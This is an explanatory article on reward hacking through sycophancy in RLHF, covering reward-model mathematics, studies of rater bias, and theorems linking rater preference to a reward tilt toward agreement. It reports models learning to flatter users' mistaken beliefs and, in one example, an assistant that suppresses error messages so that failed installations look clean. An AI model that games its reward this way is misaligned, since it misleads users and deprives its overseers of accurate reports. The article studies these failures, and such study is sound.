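# Reward hacking through agreeableness: how optimisers exploit what raters notice most

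## How a reward is learned from human judgements and then maximised

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers train in stages, one of which teaches the model to give answers that people like. The standard method for this stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and expresses the prediction as a score, and the assistant learns to raise that score. Reward hacking means raising such a score in ways that do not serve its purpose. Agreeableness is a natural route, because an answer that sides with the user and sounds warm and confident can score well whether or not it is right. In April 2025, for example, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, as Lambert (2025) recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the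 method.

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his brother did not come home last night and that he must wait 24 hours before reporting him missing. One answer agrees, praises him for handling a frightening night sensibly, and suggests he ring some friends in the meantime. Another tells him that there is no such waiting period and that he should call the police now. The second answer is plainly better for the brother, but it is less pleasant to read, and a rater who has often seen the 24-hour rule in television dramas may well mark it down. The rule is a common misconception, one of 266 that *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used to test whether people and models favour a correction or a persuasive agreement.

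### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a model that can already hold a conversation, called the base policy. Developers make it by taking a network that has only learned to continue text and fine-tuning it on example answers until it replies to questions instead of continuing them. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for a language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. For example, the base policy might agree with the man's message half the time and correct him the other half.

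A rater judges answers for training and can be a paid annotator, a user or another AI model. The rater sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one, and each pick is a preference comparison. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 example answers for the first stage, 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the final optimisation. A comparison does not record why the rater chose an answer, so a vote for the agreeing answer because it was kind looks the same as a vote for it because the rater thought it was true.

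The reward model turns these picks into numbers. Usually it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score for a whole answer. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$,

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

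The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the first answer's reward minus the second's. A difference of zero gives even chances, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 3.1 is meaningful only in comparison with another answer's reward.

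Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss to minimise is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher. If 60 of every 100 raters pick the agreeing answer about the missing brother, the score difference that best fits their votes is a modest lead of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, for that answer.

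### From a score to a changed model

The last stage trains the policy to score highly without moving too far from where it began. Formally, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's answers, and the right-hand term is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become. It is zero when nothing has changed, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that the base policy would almost never have given. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. When optimisation goes wrong, Lambert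 notes, the model can repeat text, suddenly switch languages, or produce tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in an absurd result.

The literature uses the symbol β in two opposite ways. From here on, β means optimisation pressure, so a larger β means a harder push towards reward, as in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026). Lambert and many others use the inverse of this β as a coefficient on the KL term, so a larger value in their notation holds the policy closer to its base.

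The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the missing brother example, the two answers start out equally likely, and the agreeing answer's reward is 0.41 higher. At β = 1 the policy agrees 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' split. At β = 5 it agrees 88 per cent of the time, and at β = 10 more than 98 per cent, although the raters are no surer than before. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows how a mild preference among people can become a nearly fixed response in a model.

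Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to apply pressure, and it is convenient for experiments because the model doesn't need retraining. It draws N answers from the base policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 1 it is just the base policy, and raising N increases the pressure. If half of all draws agree with the man and every agreeing draw outscores every correcting one, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four draws are corrections, which happens one time in sixteen. Sharma and colleagues went up to N = 32 in one test and N = 4,096 in another.

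For mathematics and code, developers now supplement RLHF with rewards from programs that check the answer. Lambert assigns preference training the qualities that are hard to check this way, mainly style and the subtler human preferences. No program can check whether a reply to a frightened man struck the right balance between comfort and correction, so that score still comes from somebody's judgement. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, using methods such as direct preference optimisation, but the objective is the same.

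### What a term of the reward is

It is common to hear that a reward model "has a term for agreement" or "has a term for length". Taken literally this is false. The reward is the output of a neural network with, often, billions of parameters, and nobody has written a sum into it. But a sum can approximate how the output depends on properties of the answer:

$$r(x,y) \;\approx\; w_1 f_1(x,y) + w_2 f_2(x,y) + \dots$$

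Each $f$ is a feature, a measurable property of an answer such as its length, its correctness or whether it agrees with the user. Each $w$ is a weight, the amount the reward rises when its feature rises by one unit. A term is one feature multiplied by its weight.

This approximation can predict human choices almost as well as a large preference model, even with few features. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's comparison data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a weighted sum of these features inside the same logistic function as above. On pairs not used for fitting, the sum predicted the human choice 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Similar accuracy does not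 prove that the network relies on the same features, or even that the two make errors on the same pairs.

Other researchers have produced longer lists. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) sums over 50 features, each a phrase in ordinary English. On Anthropic's comparisons, "includes educational content" has a weight of +0.283 and "implies a misunderstanding" has a weight of −0.215. The second phrase doesn't specify whose misunderstanding it is. If it is the user's, the weight would directly penalise correcting people. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the sum into the reward model itself, with an explicit weight on each readable feature of the network's internal activity. A feature that responds to guidance, encouragement and support has a weight of +0.00036. The sizes of the weights can't be compared between the two papers because the features are on different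 scales.

Treating a reward as a weighted sum of features has limits. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) wrote a reward by hand from length, lack of repetition and relevance to the question, then trained models on it to see whether the score from a strong learned reward model would rise with it. Multiplying the features worked better than adding them, which makes sense because another hundred words can improve a relevant answer but not an irrelevant one. They also dropped the length bonus for questions with one right answer. A feature's weight is therefore best read as a local average that holds for the kinds of prompts and answers it came from. The weight also has nothing to act on when the feature doesn't vary among the answers a policy currently gives, as with agreement in a policy that agrees every time.

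### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and sycophancy

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, as distinct from the quality it stands for. The standard warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, whose original remark was about statistical regularities that collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

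Much of what people tell an assistant is true, so an answer that agrees with them is correct more often than not, and rewarding agreement mostly rewards being right. Under optimisation pressure, however, a policy can collect the same reward by also agreeing when the person is wrong, as with the man and his 24 hours.

Definitions of reward hacking vary in strictness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as optimisation systematically shifting probability towards answers that maximise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. The wider sense used here also includes cases where true quality stays the same as the score rises. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting because the model has become better at something that was not quite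 the goal, rather than memorising its examples. Despite the word "hacking", the mathematics above does not require the model to intend anything.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user when correction or qualification is called for. Sharma and colleagues define it more loosely, as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Their measure of agreement does not depend on whether the belief is true, so it measures sycophancy only on prompts where the user is wrong.

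That restriction matters because agreement is often right, and a model that contradicted everybody would be useless even though it would never be sycophantic. If the man had written that he was about to call the police, the best answer would have been to agree that he should. Warmth is often right too, and a good correction of his mistake would be kind. Agreeableness is broader than sycophancy, and much of it is good manners.

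### Three gaps

Between a good answer and a high score there are three places where things can go wrong.

One gap is between what is good and what raters prefer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured it by asking paid evaluators, who earned a bonus for being right, to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They had three minutes and could see a model's answer and argument. People without a time limit had already determined the correct answers. Even before the model had any reward training, the evaluators were wrong on 41 to 43 per cent of the questions, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On computer programs, with ten minutes for each, they were wrong 31 per cent of the time.

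Another gap lies between what raters prefer and what the reward model scores. The 52-billion-parameter model above missed more than a quarter of human choices, though some of those misses must come from disagreement among the raters, which no model could predict. This gap can be small while the previous one stays wide. Wen and colleagues built a stand-in for human judgement in their programming task, rewarding a program if it passed the two simplest tests. The stand-in's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, while the correlation between actual correctness and those verdicts was only 0.49.

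The remaining gap is between how well the reward model scores familiar answers and how well it scores those that optimisation finds. Strong optimisation leads the policy to kinds of answer that the training comparisons barely covered, where, Wang and colleagues argue, superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Lambert mentions that models sometimes repeat rare tokens because these raise the reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the usual check can miss the problem, because accuracy on a benchmark's ready-made answers may be misleading about the answers the policy itself produces. Raters will have compared many politely agreeable answers, but probably none that called the man a hero for waiting, so the reward model's score for that answer is a guess.

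Agreeableness can enter at any of these points, but the raters' own preference for it is enough. Shapira and colleagues' proof assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons and a policy that optimises it exactly. If the reward model reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, and those choices favour, on average, agreeing with a mistaken user, then even mild optimisation makes the policy agree with such users more often. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would make the reward model reproduce their choices, including this bias, more accurately.

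## What raters notice and what they prefer

Raters can see some features of an answer in its text, but others depend on facts outside it. The reply that tells the man he is right to wait 24 hours agrees with him in its first sentence, and any rater can see its length and kind tone. The text doesn't show that the police don't require this wait. A rater who knows this will reject the answer at once. One who doesn't would have to suspect the claim, look it up and decide which website to trust, then do the same for every other claim in both answers.

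Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured part of this difference. They showed crowdworkers 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, and asked whether each contained any of ten kinds of error. When several people checked the same text, their agreement was 0.94 on whether a model had refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on factual errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

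A separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. These figures alone don't show whether raters overlooked the falsehoods or noticed and forgave them.

The crowdworkers also saw some texts that answered a different prompt. This made the texts irrelevant but no less accurate, yet people reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them than in others. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and that this influences their later checks. If so, adding a question about accuracy to the rating form won't fully separate a text's accuracy from its appeal.

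### Confident wording and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects the errors raters catch by giving models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers checked the answers, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
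|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The cautious answers had the fewest errors but appeared to have the most. They were accurate partly because they were shorter and so made fewer claims. The researchers' figures are based on only about 60 answers per style, so the differences within their column may be partly due to chance, but the difference between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent is too large to be explained that way.

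The crowdworkers could have caught more errors, since their instructions included checking facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. The people who gave only an overall score earned 30 pence a pair at a similar hourly rate, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

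More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues could not tell from this whether confidence made answers seem better or whether better answers seemed more confident. Complicated language correlated less strongly with quality (0.53) and made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Raters also liked longer answers, until they became repetitive.

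Hosking and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training on such scores may make models sound more assertive. Llama 2, a Meta model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality, but the models differ in many other ways.

### What a partly informed rater rewards

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF does when raters see only part of what matters. The rater in their model wants what is truly good and chooses between answers by the same logistic rule as before. The only problem is missing information. Let $s$ stand for everything relevant to a case, including facts hidden from the rater, and let $G(s)$ be its true value. The rater sees an observation $O(s)$, forms a belief $B$ about which cases could lie behind it, and averages their values:

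$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s').$$

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Training then favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, which is the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater.

Suppose, using invented numbers for the missing brother example, that agreeing with the man is worth 2 points if the 24-hour rule exists and −10 if it doesn't. Correcting him is worth −1 if the rule exists and 3 if it doesn't. A rater who is 90 per cent sure the rule exists values agreement at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 and the correction at −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. With a lead of 1.4, the agreeing answer wins 80 per cent of the time, although it is 13 points worse because the rule doesn't exist.

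The rater in this example favoured agreement because they shared the user's mistake, as people often do with common misconceptions. Nobody wanted flattery. A rater who held a false belief that the user didn't share would push the model towards correcting a user who was right.

Lang and colleagues also prove that training on appearances must go wrong in at least one of two ways. Call the amount by which a rater overvalues a case the overestimation error, and the amount by which a rater undervalues it the underestimation error. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value it appears to have. The difference between them is the average overestimation minus the average underestimation:

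$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi).$$

If the truly best policy doesn't look best, and the best-looking policy isn't truly best, then moving from the first to the second raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left-hand side grows. The right-hand side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation" when it makes a policy look better, and a fall in underestimation "overjustification" when it comes with a loss of true value.

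In their examples, an assistant installs software while the rater reads a log of its work. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the rater seldom suspects this trick, a failed installation with a clean log scores better than one with a visible error, and the assistant learns to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation, and the definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

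Overjustification appears with a different program, which normally prints nothing when installation succeeds. A rater who is too suspicious of silence will reward the assistant for printing a long report that the rater would rather not read. Some chat answers may be long-winded for the same reason, if raters give little credit for care they can't see.

More comparisons don't always let a developer learn what a rater values, even if the developer knows exactly what the rater believes. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developer can infer only the average value the rater places on the two cases, not how much the rater would object to the suppression. In general, two value functions produce identical choices if, for every observation, the difference between them averages to zero under the rater's beliefs.

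Some of the model's assumptions about raters are generous. It assumes that they weigh what they see consistently, whereas Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers let one visible flaw affect their judgement of unrelated qualities. It also assumes that raters have a single, fixed set of goals. A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly about it, would estimate its average value correctly even without seeing anything, but real raters know far less about the assistant.

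### Agreement in Anthropic's comparison data

Raters can reward agreement because they are mistaken about the facts, and they might also reward it because they like it. The regression by Sharma and colleagues, which predicted 71.3 per cent of human choices, estimates how much agreement counts. GPT-4 had labelled the features, which included truthfulness, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. Each feature was +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal.

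The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then revised that assumption using the data. Starting this way guards against reading too much into noise. The result is a range of plausible weights for each feature instead of a single figure.

No single feature had a large effect. When two answers were otherwise equal, an advantage in one feature raised the chance that raters preferred an answer from 50 to at most about 56 per cent. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features, and raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data and with individual features removed. Agreement remained among the most predictive features in every version, though authoritativeness was more predictive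 in some.

GPT-4 assigned the truthfulness labels and may have failed to recognise some true answers. Because users are often right, the regression could then have attributed some of the effect of truth to agreement. The regression also gives agreement one weight for all prompts, so it can't show whether people like agreement as much when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested that case directly with a set of misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between the persuasive agreement and a correction that explained the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those to which the model Claude 2 assigned a higher probability of being true. The 24-hour rule was in the third of eight difficulty levels, with the eighth the hardest.

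This test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, but it was easy in that the crowdworkers had not expressed the mistaken belief themselves and so had no pride to protect. Their choices are better evidence of whether people can recognise a convincing falsehood than of whether they enjoy hearing that they are right.

### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

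In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated justified from unjustified agreement in three collections of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena is a public platform where people compare answers, usually from two different models, and vote for the better one. Community Alignment is a Meta collection in which people from five countries choose among four answers.

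A language model graded every conversation in which the user made a claim. It labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and placed each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable. A difference of zero would mean that raters favoured neither the more agreeable answers nor the less agreeable ones.

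The preferred answer was slightly more agreeable on average in all three collections. In HH-RLHF it was more agreeable in 35.5 per cent of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. Ties were even more common in the other two, reaching 70 per cent in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for all conversations and for some types of claim.

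| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

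The gaps are often largest where agreement is appropriate, and in those cases even a rater who cares only about accuracy would favour the agreeing answer. Raters also marked down needless contradiction. In Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer pushed back wrongly in 6.3 per cent of comparisons, compared with 2.2 per cent where only the preferred answer did.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer agreement. That is a fair reading of the averages, but Shapira and colleagues' argument depends on what raters reward when the user is wrong, and there the collections differ. In the moral and interpersonal category, which includes cases such as a tenant who wants to punish his landlord with fake reviews, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the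 user's claim was invalid. In Community Alignment, the gap was −2.3 points.

The gap of 23.4 is more secure than the −2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report only categories with more than 100 comparisons. If a category had just over 100, with about half of them ties, the standard error would be around 7 points. A gap of 23.4 would still be clearly positive, but the true value behind the −2.3 could easily be zero, as could the one behind the +3.4 in HH-RLHF.

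The grading is another source of uncertainty. On a test set, the grader matched people's verdicts about inappropriate agreement more than 90 per cent of the time. But when two other language models graded the same preference data, each pair of graders agreed only 54 to 61 per cent of the time on which answer was more agreeable or whether the two were tied. The overall gap was still positive in every collection with all three graders. Random grading errors tend to shrink a gap, so the raters' preference could be stronger than measured.

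Raters also favoured agreeable answers more strongly when the user sounded defensive or seemed to be looking for approval. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for valid claims was +21.8 points with these users and +13.4 with users who invited feedback. When users who invited feedback were wrong, the gap was −3.5. Voters in Chatbot Arena are the users themselves, so this suggests that some people who ask for correction reward it.

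### What raters are asked to do

The collections' organisers asked different things of people, which may explain some of the variation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, for HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful and honest answer and told them that lying isn't helpful. Chatbot Arena voters compare models as users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these voters may just pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may think more explicitly about values.

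Community Alignment's instructions to raters fit this suggestion poorly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the instructions, which told raters to rely only on their own opinion, to ignore what the company or other people might value, and to rank answers by their personal preferences, values and interests. If inviting raters to follow their own taste were enough to make them prefer flattery, Community Alignment should have had the largest gap, but it had the smallest.

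The instructions may do more to explain the difference between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Their overall gaps are similar, but on invalid moral claims the gap is much smaller in HH-RLHF, where raters were told to reward honesty. Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence that the task given to raters affects their scores. When people had to check for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed those errors more closely than those of people without a checklist.

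Other differences could matter just as much. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, so they have a personal stake in whether the replies agree with them. Community Alignment's raters began with prepared prompts and only later wrote their own. They were also better paid than many crowdworkers, at $28 to $90 an hour, and could ask questions during a training phase.

The kinds of answers raters compared also differed. In Chatbot Arena, the answers come from two separate models, which may differ in ability, answer length and tone as well as agreeableness. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues generated four answers meant to express different values. An answer can express religious or secular values without being more or less agreeable, which may be one reason for the many ties.

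Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this design. When they drew four answers from a model in the ordinary way, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none that put security first. Raters can't express a preference for an answer they don't see. In our example, too, if both answers tell the man to wait, the rater's choice can't show whether they would have preferred a correction.

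Community Alignment's raters did not consistently resist agreement either. Among those in the United States, the gap was +10.1 points on invalid factual claims (from 375 comparisons) and −14.2 on contested claims about the user's own character or abilities. These raters seem to have accepted agreement with factual mistakes but disliked undeserved reassurance. Measuring how much the instructions matter would require giving similar people the same pairs of answers under different instructions, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not do.

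When people explain their own choices, they give agreement a smaller role. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds discussed values and controversial subjects with language models and explained their choices. Even in these conversations, people's preferences depended mostly on general qualities of the answer and less on shared values. But stated reasons can't rule out influences that raters haven't noticed. For example, a rater who trusts an answer because it sounds confident may sincerely describe it as accurate.

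### What agreeable answers do to users

Ordinary users also act as raters when they vote or press a thumbs-up button, and they have even less reason than a paid rater to check an answer that agrees with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone has seen some evidence $d_0$ and tells a chatbot his best guess, $h^*$. A neutral chatbot would offer a fresh example $d_1$ from the world as it is. A sycophantic one picks an example that fits the guess. If the person takes it for independent evidence, his beliefs on average don't move:

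$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0).$$

The average is over the guesses people might make and the examples they would then receive. As a group, they get no closer to the truth. But each person keeps seeing examples that fit their guess and grows more confident in it, whether or not it is right.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people with a variation on a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, and a chatbot gave them more examples over three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two, and an example like 8, 10, 12 appears to confirm that guess.

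With randomly chosen examples, 29.5 per cent of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. When the examples were chosen to contradict participants' guesses, 14.1 per cent found the rule, compared with 8.4 per cent when the examples were chosen to confirm them, but this difference could be due to chance. Of the participants whose chatbot was instructed to praise them, 11.8 per cent found the rule. Praise alone therefore did no visible harm compared with the ordinary chatbot, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more.

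Batista and Griffiths did not ask whether people preferred the unhelpful chatbots, but they summarise two experiments that bear on this. Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet participants rated its answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic advice about personal conflicts left people less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were in the right, but people trusted the sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

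Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that, in the same research, AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than other people did, even when the behaviour was unsafe or unethical. A user in such a conversation hears only his own side of the quarrel and the assistant's approval of it. He can't compare the answer with franker advice, and he may well give it a thumbs-up. Lang and colleagues note that OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to use such feedback for training.

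## How a reward model turns judgements into weights

A preference comparison doesn't record why an answer won, so the weight a reward model gives to correctness depends on both how often raters notice errors and how much they care about them.

### How noticing changes a weight

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose raters value correctness at 2.0 and agreement at 0.5 in log-odds. The log-odds of a win are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a win to that of a loss, and in the Bradley–Terry model they equal the difference in reward. Raters always notice whether an answer agrees with the user, but notice whether it is correct only 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise, correctness doesn't influence their choice.

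Take two answers that differ only in correctness. Raters who notice the difference pick the right answer 88 per cent of the time, which is σ(2.0), and the others choose at random. Overall, the right answer wins with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.881 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.576.$$

A win rate of 57.6 per cent corresponds to log-odds of 0.31, so correctness gets a weight of 0.31. When two answers differ only in agreement, the agreeing one wins 62.2 per cent of the time, which gives agreement a weight of 0.50. Agreement gets the larger weight even though raters care four times as much about correctness.

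More generally, if raters value a feature at $w$ and notice it with probability $q$, its fitted weight is

$$\hat{w} = \sigma^{-1}\!\left(q\,\sigma(w) + \frac{1-q}{2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a probability back into log-odds. Caring more can raise this weight only so far. Even if raters never knowingly picked a wrong answer, the right one would win only 60 per cent of the time, and the weight on correctness would be 0.41, still below agreement's 0.50. Noticing more helps much more. With correctness still worth 2.0, raters who noticed errors half the time would give it a weight of 0.80.

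The two features conflict when the man with the missing brother gets one answer that wrongly agrees with him and another that corrects him. Raters who notice the mistake pick the agreeing answer 18.2 per cent of the time, which is σ(0.5 − 2.0), and the others pick it 62.2 per cent of the time. The agreeing answer wins with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.182 + 0.8 \times 0.622 = 0.534,$$

or log-odds of 0.138. It would lose more often than it won if raters noticed the mistake more than 28 per cent of the time.

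Subtracting the two separate weights gives 0.50 − 0.31 = 0.19, which is more than 0.138. No weighted sum of the two features can match all three kinds of comparison exactly, because some raters saw the error and others didn't. With equal numbers of each kind of comparison, the best fit is about 0.48 for agreement and 0.33 for correctness, so the wrong answer still scores higher.

How often raters notice errors can also depend on how an answer sounds. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers caught a smaller share of the errors in authoritative prose. A reward model could therefore learn a positive weight for a confident tone because it hides mistakes, even if the raters don't care about tone.

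*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as whether the rater noticed an error. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats a randomly chosen alternative. One rater's alarm at a dangerous mistake therefore counts as one vote, the same as another's slight liking for a friendly opening.

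### Comparisons between agreeing and correcting answers

In the worked example, all agreeing answers are alike. In practice, one reply that agrees with the man may be cautious and another effusive. Shapira and colleagues allow for this variety with a quantity they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. For a prompt $x$ where the user is wrong, let $y_1$ be an agreeing answer and $y_0$ a correcting one, each drawn from the base policy's answers of that kind. The statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer:

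$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1)}\right].$$

In the worked example, $B$ is 0.138.

Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can show which kind of answer raters prefer. A comparison between two agreeing answers can't show how either would do against a correction. Similarly, matches within a football league can rank its teams, but only matches between leagues can show which league is stronger.

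Theorem 4 in the paper connects $B$ to the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If some set of rewards reproduces the raters' choices exactly through the Bradley–Terry formula, then a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons has a positive tilt if and only if $B$ is positive. This is because an exact fit makes the reward difference in each pair equal to the log-odds of the raters' choice. Over all mixed pairs, the average reward difference is the tilt and the average log-odds is $B$, so the two are equal.

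Averaging log-odds is not the same as counting wins. Suppose raters mildly prefer nine in ten of the agreeing answers to a correction, by 60 to 40. The tenth tells the man that the police would only laugh at him, and raters choose it over a correction just 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of mixed comparisons. But each mild preference contributes +0.41 and each strong objection −4.60, so

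$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09,$$

and the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when agreeing answers win almost every comparison.

An objection is strong in this sense only if nearly all raters reject the answer, and for that nearly all of them must see what is wrong with it. In the worked example, four raters in five miss the error, so the agreeing answer would win 49.8 per cent of the time even if the raters who see it always rejected the answer. Rare strong objections can therefore protect against obvious mistakes but not against plausible ones like the 24-hour rule.

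Theorem 4 also requires that a single score for each answer can represent raters' choices, but those choices may be circular. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent, and c to b 64 per cent. No scores can put b above d, d above c and c above b. In this case $B$ is +0.316, but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.066.

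Theorem 5 limits how far apart the two can be. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' true probabilities and those the reward model implies, and suppose all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{reward tilt} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

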